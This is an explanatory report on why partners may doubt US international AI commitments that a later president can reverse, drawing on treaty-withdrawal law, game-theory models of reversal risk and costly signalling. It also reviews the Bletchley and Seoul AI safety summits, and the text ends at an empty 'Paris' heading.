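# Credibility of international AI commitments when American policy can reverse

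## What an international commitment is and how American policy can reverse it

An international commitment is a state's public promise to act, or refrain from acting, in a stated way. Governments have made such promises about artificial intelligence, including about testing models for dangerous abilities and keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons. The United States leads in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so agreements on AI safety depend heavily on what it promises. But a new president, or a sitting one who has a change of mind, can undo much of what the country has promised.

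A partner is any other state, ally or rival, that has to decide how to respond to an American commitment. Suppose the United States offers to hold back a certain kind of training run if a partner does the same. Because the next government may drop the commitment, its value to the partner depends on its credibility, which is how likely other states think the United States is to keep it. A partner with doubts can discount the commitment instead of refusing the deal, offering less in return because the promise may not last.

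### Reversal, withdrawal and cheating

A reversal is an open change of policy that ends a commitment or leaves it with no practical effect, whether or not the change breaks any law. Withdrawal is a narrower term for a formal and usually lawful exit from an agreement under its own terms. Cheating means secretly breaking an agreement while claiming to keep it.

*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) explains why states that want out of a treaty so often leave publicly rather than cheat, even though international monitoring is weak. A state that follows the exit procedure cannot be brought before the treaty's tribunal for no longer complying, and the remaining members gain no right to break the treaty in return. States can also leave to apply pressure. The United States quit the International Labor Organization and UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, in the 1970s and 1980s, and came back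 after both had changed their behavior.

Cheating and open withdrawal call for different remedies. A partner worried about cheating wants verification, a way to check that the other party is keeping the agreement. Verification doesn't help when a president openly withdraws, but a notice period does. This is the time an agreement requires between announcing withdrawal and leaving, and it gives the other parties a chance to adjust.

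A government can also stop meeting a commitment openly and without giving notice of withdrawal. The United States did this in 2025, while it was still a party to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty under which governments negotiate on climate. It stayed away from key meetings and failed to submit a mandatory report on its emissions, according to Just Security's January 2026 analysis, *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*. A partner can protect itself against this kind of reversal mostly in advance, by keeping its own obligations easy to suspend or by preferring promises that people in American politics other than the president have reasons to defend.

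### From a speech to a Senate treaty

American commitments come in several legal forms, listed here from the lightest to the heaviest.

| Form | Who makes it | Who can end it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | The president or a senior official | The president or a successor | At once |
| Political declaration: a joint statement that states endorse without taking on legal duties | The president or a delegate | The president | At once |
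| Executive order: an instruction to federal agencies | The president | The president, with a new order | The same day, though agencies may need months to undo their own rules |
| Executive agreement on the president's sole authority | The president, within the office's own constitutional powers | The president | After the notice period, if there is one |
| Executive agreement with approval by statute | The president, with a simple majority in both houses of Congress | The president claims the power; only Congress can repeal the statute | After the notice period |
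| Senate treaty | The president, with two-thirds of the senators present | In practice the president | After the notice period, often six months or a year |

Unlike the other instruments, an executive order contains no promise to foreigners. It still matters to them as a sign that the United States is doing at home what its diplomats have promised abroad.

The important legal line is between the executive order and the executive agreement, which is an international agreement the president makes without the Senate's two-thirds vote. A president who reverses an executive order, or anything below it, breaks no international obligation. To other states, the executive agreement and the two forms above it bind the country equally. International law has no separate category for executive agreements. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the rules between states, any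 written agreement governed by international law counts as a treaty. The three forms differ in how many people in American politics had to agree before the country made the commitment.

An international agreement usually sets its own rules for withdrawal. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) explains that an exit that ignores those rules has no legal effect, and a state that stops performing anyway remains a party, possibly one in breach. If an agreement has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention presumes that no party may withdraw unilaterally, but where the circumstances imply a right to leave, it requires twelve months' notice. The United States nonetheless purported to leave a protocol on consular disputes with immediate effect. When one state leaves a multilateral treaty, the treaty normally stays in force for the others, but a bilateral agreement, such as one Washington and Beijing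 might sign, ends for both as soon as either withdraws.

Partners and the public cannot always see what the United States has promised. A federal statute requires the executive branch to report its agreements to Congress. *Why We're Suing the State Department Over International Agreements* (Anderson, 2026) explains a suit by the legal publication Lawfare over the State Department's failure to disclose agreements and nonbinding instruments that the Trump administration has made. On August 31, 2026, a federal court in Washington rejected almost all of the government's motion to dismiss.

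American commitments on AI have so far mostly taken less binding forms. The statements the United States has endorsed at international AI summits since 2023 are political declarations, as is the one it launched on military uses of AI. Executive Order 14110, President Joe Biden's main instrument on AI safety, lasted from October 2023 until Donald Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025. The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty, in September 2024, but signing alone did not make the United States a party.

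### Why a president can leave a treaty alone

A Senate treaty would not necessarily prevent a reversal, because the Constitution requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators present to enter a treaty but has no provision on leaving one. In the nineteenth century, American officials assumed that the president needed authorization from Congress to withdraw. Today the usual assumption is that the president does not. *The Breakdown of International Treaties* (Nzelibe, 2018) notes this shift, citing the work of the legal historian Curtis Bradley.

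The courts have let the newer practice stand without endorsing it. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter ended the mutual defense treaty with Taiwan without explicit approval from Congress, and Senator Barry Goldwater sued. The federal appeals court in Washington sided with Carter, but according to the Congressional Research Service, it held only that no vote was necessary in the circumstances of that case. Carter had stopped recognizing Taiwan's government, and the Senate had already consented to a treaty with a termination clause. The Supreme Court then disposed of *Goldwater v. Carter* without a majority opinion and without answering the constitutional question. When President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2001, Representative Dennis Kucinich sued, and a district court ruled that the matter was a political question that it could not decide.

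*Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026) reviews this history because of a new case. On January 7, 2026, Trump directed withdrawal from more than 60 international agreements and organizations, including the UNFCCC, which the Senate had approved without opposition in 1992 and no country had ever left. The United Nations has since received the formal notice, and the exit takes effect on February 27, 2027, according to E&E News' *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty* (2026). So far, Senate consent has given the other parties only a year's warning.

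Lawyers still disagree about whether Congress could change this. The mainstream position is in the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law*, a 2018 scholarly summary of the law. It holds that a president may withdraw from a treaty if international law allows it and neither the Senate, in its resolution of consent, nor Congress, by statute, has set limits. On that view, Congress can restrict the president's power to withdraw whenever it chooses.

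The Open Skies Treaty, an agreement on reconnaissance flights, required members to give six months' notice before leaving. Congress had ordered the president to notify it at least 120 days before giving other members that notice. In 2020, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel rejected the order as an unconstitutional intrusion on the president's conduct of diplomacy, according to Brookings' *Congress's control over treaties*. *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (Sokol, 2026) traces the claim of exclusive presidential authority back to that opinion. If the claim is right, a statute against withdrawal would do little to stop a president from withdrawing.

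Congress has since barred presidents from withdrawing from NATO on their own, apparently the first law of its kind, so the question could now be tested directly in court. Judges may be more willing to hear such a case than they were in 1979. The same Congressional Research Service analysis cites *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), in which the Supreme Court held that when a president defies a statute because he considers it an intrusion on presidential power, courts should decide the constitutional question. A plaintiff would still need standing to sue, meaning an injury that a court accepts as grounds for a case.

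Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, argues in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* (2018) that the Constitution gives presidents no general authority to quit agreements alone. He proposes a "mirror image" rule, under which leaving a treaty would take approval from Congress or two-thirds of the Senate, much as joining it did. No court has adopted the rule. Practice matters more than the scholarship to a partner weighing an American signature now, because unless Congress acts and the courts back it, whether the United States stays in a treaty depends mostly on the sitting president.

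### Whether treaties last longer

A partner could still learn something about a president's intentions from a Senate vote, even if the vote does not prevent a later reversal. Winning two-thirds of the Senate takes time and favors, and presidents may be willing to make that effort only for promises they mean to keep. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko (2019) tested whether agreements made that way last longer.

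The data cover 7,966 agreements, signed and ratified between 1982 and 2012, from *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's annual list. An agreement counted as ended when it dropped off the list from one year to the next. About 5 percent were Senate treaties, and the rest were various kinds of executive agreements. By the end of the observation period, a fifth had gone out of force, after an average of 7.3 years.

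Nyarko analyzed these lifetimes with a method from medical research, the Cox proportional hazards model:

*h*(*t* | *x*) = *h*₀(*t*) · e^(*xβ*)

Here *h*(*t* | *x*) is the rate at which agreements with characteristics *x* end at age *t*, among those that have survived to that age. The baseline rate *h*₀(*t*) can take any shape over time. Each characteristic, such as being a Senate treaty, multiplies the baseline by a constant factor, and the estimate of *β* gives its size. Treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements, even after adjusting for subject area, partner country, the president in office and how hard it was for that president to get legislation through the Senate. Nyarko concludes that partners have reason to trust a promise more when it comes as a treaty, and that presidents who stopped using treaties would lose a way to show they are serious.

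But an agreement can disappear from a list without having been broken. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko left out how long the parties meant each agreement to last. The United States and Taiwan made four food-aid agreements between 1957 and 1967, each covering different commodities and quantities. Nyarko's method counts the end of each agreement of this type as a death, although the cooperation continued throughout. The United States took part in 76 of the 234 agreements in Koremenos's own random sample from around the world. Among those 76, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a fixed term and to deal with subjects where conditions change unpredictably. She adds that some treaties may last because they require so little of the parties.

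This objection seriously weakens the inference, though not the finding that treaties stay in force longer. The comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from presidents keeping their word and how much from short agreements expiring on schedule. It also includes agreements only up to 2012, before the recent series of American exits from climate agreements.

Nzelibe doubts that broad consent protects a treaty. He argues that treaties that pass without a fight are the fragile ones, because no interest group has had to organize for them and none defends them later. Investment treaties passed easily through legislatures and then suffered a wave of withdrawals and renegotiations, while trade agreements, which passed narrowly after bitter struggles, lasted. The trade half of the contrast is weaker now, because American vetoes on new judges have kept the World Trade Organization's appeals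 body from hearing cases since December 2019. The UNFCCC fits his argument rather well, since the Senate consented to it unanimously in 1992 and Congress did nothing to stop the exit in 2026. An AI treaty that everyone could vote for because it placed no burden on anyone would have the same weakness.

### Reversals in both directions

A new president can also restore a commitment that a predecessor abandoned. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Barack Obama, withdrew under Trump, rejoined on Biden's first day in office and withdrew again under Trump. Rejoining the UNFCCC could be nearly as quick. Nevitt and Patel think the Senate's 1992 consent remains valid. If they are right, a president taking office in January 2029 could return the country to both agreements within 120 days. Scientific American reports that other experts believe the consent lapses once the country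 leaves. Partners therefore have to plan their own policies for years without knowing whether the United States will leave or rejoin next.

There is a real case for letting governments reverse their commitments. Voters who elect a president on a promise to change foreign policy are entitled to see it change, and an agreement that nobody could leave would let one administration bind all its successors. International law leaves room for reversal through exit clauses. Helfer describes these as a way for states to deal openly with shifting domestic preferences, and as a way out for members that would otherwise stay in and habitually break the rules. Governments will also commit to more if they can leave when the benefits disappoint. But Helfer also sees a danger that the same freedom invites opportunism once other states have done their part.

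Koremenos's coffee example suggests a way to accommodate changes of circumstance without an exit. In 1962 Brazil and Colombia wanted to fix their large export quotas permanently, while African producers with growing harvests wanted room to expand. Because the agreement had a set end date and a renegotiation clause, all of them could keep it until it expired, and they redistributed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Rules for AI models face at least as much uncertainty as coffee prices did, so a short promise with a renewal date may be more believable than a permanent one.

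## A model of a promise that the next government may break

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes it possible to calculate how much an expected reversal takes off the value of a promise. Scholars of international cooperation usually start from the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries have each promised to hold back a risky kind of AI training. In every round, each country either cooperates by holding back or defects by going ahead. There are four possible payoffs:

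- *T*, the temptation, for going ahead while the other country holds back
- *R*, the reward, when both hold back
- *P*, the punishment, when both go ahead
- *S*, the "sucker's payoff", for holding back alone

The payoffs rank *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. *R* also has to exceed the average of *T* and *S*, or the two countries would do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other.

If there is only one round, both countries defect. Defecting gives each a better outcome whatever the other does, because *T* is greater than *R* and *P* is greater than *S*. Both end up with *P*, although both would prefer *R*.

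Cooperation becomes possible when the game repeats, because each country can make its future cooperation depend on what the other does now. *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (McGillivray and Smith, 2000) analyzes the harshest strategy of this kind, the "grim trigger", in which a country cooperates until the other defects once and then never cooperates again. Whether that threat is enough to sustain cooperation depends on the discount factor *d*, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit of benefit received one period later. At *d* = 0.95, a benefit of 100 next year is worth 95 today.

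A country that keeps its promise forever gets

*R* + *dR* + *d*²*R* + … = *R* / (1 − *d*)

A country that breaks it gets the temptation payoff once and the punishment payoff in every later round:

*T* + *dP* + *d*²*P* + … = *T* + *dP* / (1 − *d*)

Keeping the promise is at least as good when

*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

The top of the fraction is the one-time gain from breaking the promise, and the bottom is that gain plus *R* − *P*, the loss in each later round. If permanent retaliation can't support cooperation, no milder punishment can. In practice, cooperation is more fragile than the formula implies, because governments misread each other and may retaliate by mistake.

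### Adding an election

In the standard model, a country is a single player whose preferences never change. To allow for elections, let *q* be the reversal risk, the probability that the American government ends the commitment between one round and the next. Assume that the partner sees a reversal before making its next move, and that both countries defect in every round after that.

Call the value of keeping the deal *V*. The partner gets *R* now. In the next round it is in the same position again with probability 1 − *q*, and in permanent mutual defection with probability *q*:

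*V* = *R* + *d*[(1 − *q*)*V* + *qP* / (1 − *d*)]

Breaking the deal still brings *T* + *dP* / (1 − *d*). Subtracting the value of permanent mutual defection, *P* / (1 − *d*), from both options leaves a simpler comparison:

(*R* − *P*) / (1 − *d*(1 − *q*)) ≥ *T* − *P*

This rearranges to

*d*(1 − *q*) ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

The right side is the same as before. On the left, the risk of reversal lowers the discount factor, so a patient partner acts like an impatient one. The same reasoning applies to the sitting American president, who has less to lose by breaking the deal now if a successor will probably end it anyway.

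Suppose each round lasts one presidential term, with *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1. The threshold is then (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. A discount factor of 0.95 a year comes to about 0.81 over four years, so cooperation holds comfortably without reversal risk. Now suppose the presidency has a 0.5 chance of changing party, and a president from the other party has a 0.8 chance of reversing the commitment. Then *q* = 0.4, and the left side falls from 0.81 to 0.49, just under the threshold. Measured against mutual defection, the reversal risk lowers the value to the partner of keeping the deal from 10.8 to 3.9, while breaking it is worth 4.

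The margin is thin, and cooperation would have survived a reversal risk of 0.38. The result also depends on the length of a round. With four-year rounds, a country that breaks the deal gets the temptation payoff for a whole term before the other responds. If the partner can detect a breach and respond within a year, the comparison should use yearly figures. A risk of 0.4 a term, spread evenly, is about 0.12 a year, and 0.95 × 0.88 is 0.84, far above 0.5. Verification can therefore make a partner more willing to accept the risk of withdrawal, because it shortens the time needed to respond to cheating.

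The assumption that the partner sees a reversal in time matters too. Helfer points out that theorists of international relations long framed a treaty party's choice as cooperation or defection, leaving out lawful exit with notice. A partner with warning gets *P* after a reversal, but a partner caught by surprise gets *S* for a round. If it has to choose its move before learning what the new government has done, the condition becomes stricter:

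*d*(1 − *q*) ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*) + [*q* / (1 − *q*)] × (*P* − *S*) / (*T* − *P*)

With *S* = 0 and the other numbers unchanged, the highest reversal risk at which cooperation survives drops from 0.39 to 0.27. A notice period or an escape clause that forces a government to show its intentions could make up that difference.

### What a partner would give for the promise

Cooperation is rarely all or nothing, and a partner usually has to decide how much costly restraint to offer in exchange. Suppose the exchange brings the partner a benefit *b* in each year that the American commitment lasts, and that the first year is certain. If the commitment has a yearly reversal risk *h*, the total is worth

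*b* + *d*(1 − *h*)*b* + *d*²(1 − *h*)²*b* + … = *b* / (1 − *d*(1 − *h*))

At *d* = 0.95, a promise that is sure to last is worth 20*b*. With *h* = 0.12, the promise has an 88 percent chance of surviving any given year, but it is worth about 6.1*b*, or about 70 percent less.

Reversal risk mostly deters concessions that a partner cannot take back. Suppose the partner must scrap computing hardware at a one-time cost of 10*b*. That is a good deal if the American promise is permanent and a bad one if the promise is worth 6.1*b*. But if the partner bears the cost of its restraint year by year and can stop as soon as the United States does, the risk reduces its costs and benefits in the same proportion, and a deal whose benefits exceed its costs in a single year is still worth making. *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy* (Myrick, 2022) quotes a similar prediction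 from 2018 by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, who wrote that countries that do not expect American commitments to survive a change of president will be less likely to make "significant or painful concessions".

A reversal can also leave the partner worse off than if it had never agreed. It may have paused its own AI program and lost its engineers by the time the United States starts training again. If being caught exposed costs the partner *L*, the value of the promise becomes

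(*b* − *dhL*) / (1 − *d*(1 − *h*))

or about 6.1*b* − 0.7*L* with the same numbers. A loss equal to three years of benefits brings the value down to 4.0*b*. If the loss is more than about 8.8 years of benefits, the partner should refuse the promise even when it is free.

### When the risk falls

American reversals cluster at inaugurations rather than occurring at a steady rate of 12 percent a year, so the value of a promise depends on when in the term a president makes it. The table uses the same discount factor and, except in the first row, a 40 percent risk of reversal per term from a change of president.

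| Promise and risk | Value to the partner |
|---|---|
| No risk of reversal | 20*b* |
| Risk spread evenly over the years | 6.1*b* |
| Risk only at inaugurations; promise made just after one | 7.3*b* |
| Risk only at inaugurations; promise made a year before one | 5.1*b* |
| Promise made just after an inauguration, with an added 5 percent risk each year that the sitting president reverses it | 5.7*b* |

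A partner should therefore offer more at the start of a presidency than near the end. It can also protect itself by scheduling irreversible steps for after an election. Such planning helps little against reversals in the middle of a term, such as the second Trump administration's changes to its own rules on exporting AI chips. These have no scheduled date, so they are more likely to catch a partner unprepared.

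The risk of reversal takes away a smaller share of a promise's value when advances in AI would soon make the promise less useful anyway. Suppose that a promise about today's models loses 30 percent of its usefulness each year as the technology moves on. It is then worth only 3.0*b* without reversal risk, and 2.4*b* with a yearly risk of 0.12. The risk now removes a fifth of the value instead of 70 percent, because less of the value lies in later years, when a reversal is more likely to have happened.

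But fast progress can also raise the temptation to defect. In an example from McGillivray and Smith, *T* = 4, *R* = 3 and *P* = 2, so cooperation needs a discount factor of at least 0.5. If the temptation payoff jumps to 10 for a single round, the requirement rises to 0.875. Two countries with a yearly discount factor of 0.95 could keep cooperating through that round if both expected the deal to last. A reversal risk of 0.12 a year lowers the effective factor to 0.84, and the deal fails. A breakthrough that gave one side a large lead for a year could have the same effect.

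Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider an extreme version of this problem. Their subject is how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They worry about a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get one's way across all forms of power and keep it indefinitely, though they doubt that AI will necessarily make this possible. A rival that fears it might attack early. In their model the rival holds off only if

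*p* ≤ *c* / *V*<sub>B</sub>

where *p* is the chance that a restrained American government turns aggressive before it gains the advantage, *c* is what a preventive war would cost the rival, and *V*<sub>B</sub> is the harm to the rival if the United States dominates it. A rival that considers domination ten times as bad as war will accept a chance of at most one in ten. Most reversals of AI policy would not make the United States aggressive in this sense, so *p* should be much smaller than *q*. Still, the formula shows why a rival may care about a fairly unlikely change of government.

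Patell and Guest distinguish "type shift", a change in a government's aims, from "power shift", in which the aims stay the same but AI greatly increases the gains from breaking a promise. They also note, more hopefully, that a rival that expects to catch up needs the promise to last only until it does. If the dangerous period lasts two years and falls within one presidency, the next inauguration matters much less, although the sitting president could still change their mind.

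### Tying hands and sinking costs

Partners cannot tell from words alone whether a president means to keep a promise, because a president who did not would say the same things. A signal is more informative if an insincere president would be less willing to send it. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), by the political scientist James Fearon, models one source of such signals in international crises. A leader who backs down suffers "audience costs", which are punishment by the domestic audience for failing to follow through. These grow as the public confrontation goes on, so a public threat carries more information than a private one.

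Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways to send a costly signal. A leader can tie hands, by creating audience costs that the leader suffers only after failing to follow through, or sink costs, by committing resources up front, as when a government mobilizes troops. Sunk costs add no penalty for backing down later. If they work, it is because only a government that cares about the issue would have incurred them. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, observes that scholars now usually treat commitment and signaling as alternative ways for institutions to influence states.

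Neither mechanism transfers easily to a successor. Audience costs penalize the president who made the promise. A new president who campaigned against a deal breaks no promise by leaving it, and supporters may count the exit as a promise kept. Sunk costs are evidence only of the intentions of the president who incurred them. In the worked example, tying hands lowers the chance that the president who made the commitment will abandon it, but does not directly change the 0.8 chance that a president from the other party will.

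Patell and Guest find a further problem with sunk costs when the possible gains are very large. An aggressive government benefits at least as much as a restrained one from calming its rivals, because it wants time to build up its power. It will therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained government would, so accepting one does not show rivals which kind of government they face. Tying hands can still work in their model, but only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the aggressive government's gain from breaking it. They doubt that audience costs would be that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit, and other countries would have less leverage over the United States if it had pulled far ahead of them.

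Leaders may not want to tie their hands. Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book on Cold War commitments, argues that states have mostly avoided doing so because it can drag them into the wrong war, and that leaders prefer flexible commitments with a way out. Reiter's subject is promises to fight, and a promise to limit AI training does not carry the same danger. But officials who are unsure what a technology will do in two years are likely to want flexibility just as much.

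Robert Putnam's 1988 article *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* describes another way a sincere promise can fail. In what Putnam calls involuntary defection, a negotiator cannot deliver because people at home refuse to ratify the deal. He distinguishes this from deliberately breaking a promise. A successor's reversal resembles both, since the negotiator would have kept the promise but the new government chooses not to. Partners who want to guard against such a reversal have to study the opposing political party's platform as well as the president's sincerity.

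### Punishing the leader and sparing the country

If one leader breaks a promise, partners could direct their response at that leader. In McGillivray and Smith's model, other countries refuse to cooperate with a leader who has defected against a cooperating partner, and resume cooperation as soon as someone else takes office. They offer Jordan as an example. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan because King Hussein would not enforce sanctions against Iraq. When he died in February 1999, they quickly offered money and trade to his son's government, although its policies had barely changed.

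Each country in the model has citizens and a leader. Leaders get the same payoff as everyone else, plus a benefit *J* for every period they stay in the job. After each round, the citizens can replace their leader at a cost *K*. They will replace one who has defected if

*K* ≤ (*R* − *P*)*d* / (1 − *d*)

that is, if removal costs less than all the future cooperation it restores. A leader who knows this will cooperate when

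*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *R* + *J*)

In McGillivray and Smith's example, with *T* = 4, *R* = 3 and *P* = 2, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.5 if whole countries are punished, but only about 0.09 if the punishment targets leaders who value a period in office at 10. The model also explains why voters would impose audience costs. Removing the leader restores cooperation, so voters do it even if they were happy to see the promise broken.

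This would be good news for a country whose presidents must face the voters, and it suggests that partners should reopen talks quickly after a change of government. However, several of the assumptions fit the United States badly at present:

- Both leaders have to be easy to remove. If either is secure in office, the condition goes back to that of the ordinary grim trigger, so the model offers no extra help for an agreement between Washington and Beijing.
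- A president in a second term cannot run again. If *J* is zero, the formula requires a discount factor of 1, which no real government has. The model's leaders face replacement after every round, so this overstates the problem, because a president with years left in office would still have to live with the partners' response.
- All citizens want the same thing from foreign policy. Where the parties disagree about whether an agreement was worth having, many voters will reward the president who ends it.
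- A leader who loses office never returns. McGillivray and Smith call this a technical convenience of little substantive importance, but Donald Trump lost the 2020 election and took office again in January 2025.

The model also has no equivalent of *q*, because every new leader in it faces the same incentives as the last. A partner that restores full cooperation with each new president takes the risk that the next one may reverse policy again. It would do better to forgive quickly but limit the concessions it can't take back. Researchers have had to use surveys to test how far foreign publics blame the leader and not the country.

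### Whether democracies keep their promises better

A large body of research suggests that the worry about elections is exaggerated. Kurt Gaubatz found in 1996 that alliances between democracies tended to last longer than others, and Lisa Martin argued in 2000 that involving legislatures makes a country's commitments more believable. Myrick cites both in summarizing the literature. According to this research, regular elections and checks on the executive make abrupt changes in foreign policy less likely than in autocracies, where one leader's fall can transform it.

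*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel 2009) is the most direct test of the effect of turnover. It examines whether bilateral military alliances between 1919 and 2001 were more likely to end early when a new leader came to power with the support of different domestic interests from the last one. Such changes were associated with decisions to break alliances early in nondemocracies, but had no effect on the probability of early termination in democracies. If American AI commitments behaved like democracies' alliances, a change of party would hardly matter, and the 0.8 chance of reversal in the worked example would be much too high.

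A democracy can choose how tightly to bind its successors. *Democratic Reliability, Precommitment of Successor Governments, and the Choice of Alliance Commitment* (Mattes 2012) contrasts defense pacts, which commit future leaders to close military cooperation, with consultation pacts, which leave them more discretion. Defense pacts also create joint plans, bases and officials who would resist an exit. A political declaration on AI safety leaves a successor at least as free as a consultation pact does, so the record of military alliances is a poor guide to how long such a declaration will last.

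An alliance can also last without being honored. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, judge reliability by whether states intervene for their allies rather than by how long an alliance stays in force. They argue that changes of government, together with the advantages of organized interest groups, can make a democracy's informal commitments problematic. They also argue that formal commitments improve reliability more for democracies than for other states. If they are right, that is a reason to distrust American commitments on AI, which have mostly been informal.

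Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, go further and attribute reliability to the strategic situation and opportunities to renege, rather than to domestic institutions. Their example is the NATO members closest to Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine, President Biden pledged to "defend every inch of NATO territory", but Poland still raised its military budget by 60 percent and asked to host American nuclear weapons. Poland had good reasons to arm whether or not it trusted Biden's pledge, so on its own this is weak evidence about credibility. It does show an ally adding to its own protection while staying in the alliance, which is how a partner in the model would respond to a promise it only partly believes.

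The alliance data also end in 2001, and American politics has changed since. Myrick argues that polarization, the growing distance between parties, undermines the mechanism that made democracies dependable. When the two parties want similar things abroad, a new president changes little in foreign policy. As their platforms move apart, each change of party carries a larger risk of reversal. The evidence on alliances therefore gives a partner some reason to lower its estimate of *q* for a commitment that both parties support, but much less reason to do so for one that only one party wants.

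### Costly signals about AI

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies signaling theory to AI. It uses a scheme from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021), which adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Examples for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only after breaking the promise | Public policy statements, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test models |
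| Sunk | At the start, whatever happens later | Licensing and registration requirements for algorithms, testing facilities |
| Installment | Later, whatever happens | Continuing verification of AI systems, tools that account for the chips in data centers |
| Reducible | At the start, with some of the cost recoverable depending on later conduct | Investment in more interpretable models, work on AI investment standards |

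Quek tested all four mechanisms in experiments. Each could improve credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when low.

A partner worried about the next president can judge each signal by whether that president will bear its cost. A vote at the United Nations or a speech about testing mainly ties the hands of the government that makes it. A testing facility is harder to dismiss because it will still be standing after an election, but a new government can leave it idle. Licensing rules will last longer if they are in a statute than if an agency adopted them under an executive order. Installment costs are supposed to fall due whatever happens, but a successor can cancel the budget. Even then, if the United States stopped paying for inspections, its partners would learn of the change while they still had time to adjust, and the model shows that such warning is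 valuable.

Reducible costs come closest to binding whoever is in office. Patell and Guest adapt them into an escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the United States would lose by breaking its promise. In one version, the United States would place many American AI chips in a country it has little control over. American companies or agencies could use the chips remotely as long as the government kept its promise, but the host country could seize or destroy them if the government broke it. A president who had never endorsed the promise would still lose the chips by breaking it.

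Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to this today, and are not sure that it should. The arrangement also has practical problems. If the third party returned the assets on a fixed date, a government could wait until then and break the promise the next day. A deposit large enough to restrain a country with very powerful AI might be politically impossible, and one that looks enormous now might seem trivial after a burst of economic growth. A strong enough country might also take its deposit back by force. A smaller deposit could be enough for more modest agreements, where a government would gain less by breaking its promise.

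Private companies further complicate matters because they do much of the work on frontier AI. CSET warns that their interests may differ from those of the country where they are based, and that they may weigh the costs of a signal differently from governments. Officials abroad can also read a company's actions as the state's. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers consistently treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American power. CSET expects commitments to become more credible when companies and the government send compatible messages. A developer's public commitment to test its models does not expire when the president leaves office, so it could give partners some continuity. But the developer can also drop it, and a foreign government would have no treaty under which to object.

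## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have held four summits on AI since 2023, and each has ended with a political declaration. The United States endorsed the declarations at Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul (2024) and New Delhi (2026), but refused to endorse the Paris declaration in February 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office. None of the four is legally binding, but they still show partners what each administration was willing to promise and how soon the next one stopped making the same promises.

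### Bletchley and Seoul

The British government called the first summit, on November 1 and 2, 2023, to discuss the safety of frontier AI. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand added its name in October 2024. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" by misuse or by accident, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also agreed that the developers of such models have a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe, including by testing them.

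The promises that followed were mild. The governments agreed to identify the risks they shared and study them together. At home, they would develop policies suited to those risks, including tools for testing models and more transparency from developers. They also resolved to support an international research network on frontier safety. But they would act "as appropriate", through existing forums, and their approaches could differ with national circumstances. The only promise with a date was to meet again in 2024.

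Besides signing the declaration at Bletchley, the United States announced a new AI Safety Institute to evaluate the most advanced models, as Privacy Laws & Business reported in *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023). Biden had issued his executive order a few days earlier. The United States also joined a smaller group, which did not include China, that met on the second day to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

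On May 21, 2024, the leaders of the same ten countries and the EU endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The title names innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. The leaders supported efforts to create or expand safety institutes and link them in networks, and in an annex they said they intended to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reports that they agreed to launch an international network of institutes. A larger group of ministers adopted a separate statement the next day.

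The most specific promises at Seoul came from companies. Sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, setting out what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Outsiders could check whether each company published its framework by the deadline, and only some did. The governments' declaration merely notes the commitments, so no state took responsibility for enforcing them.

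### Paris

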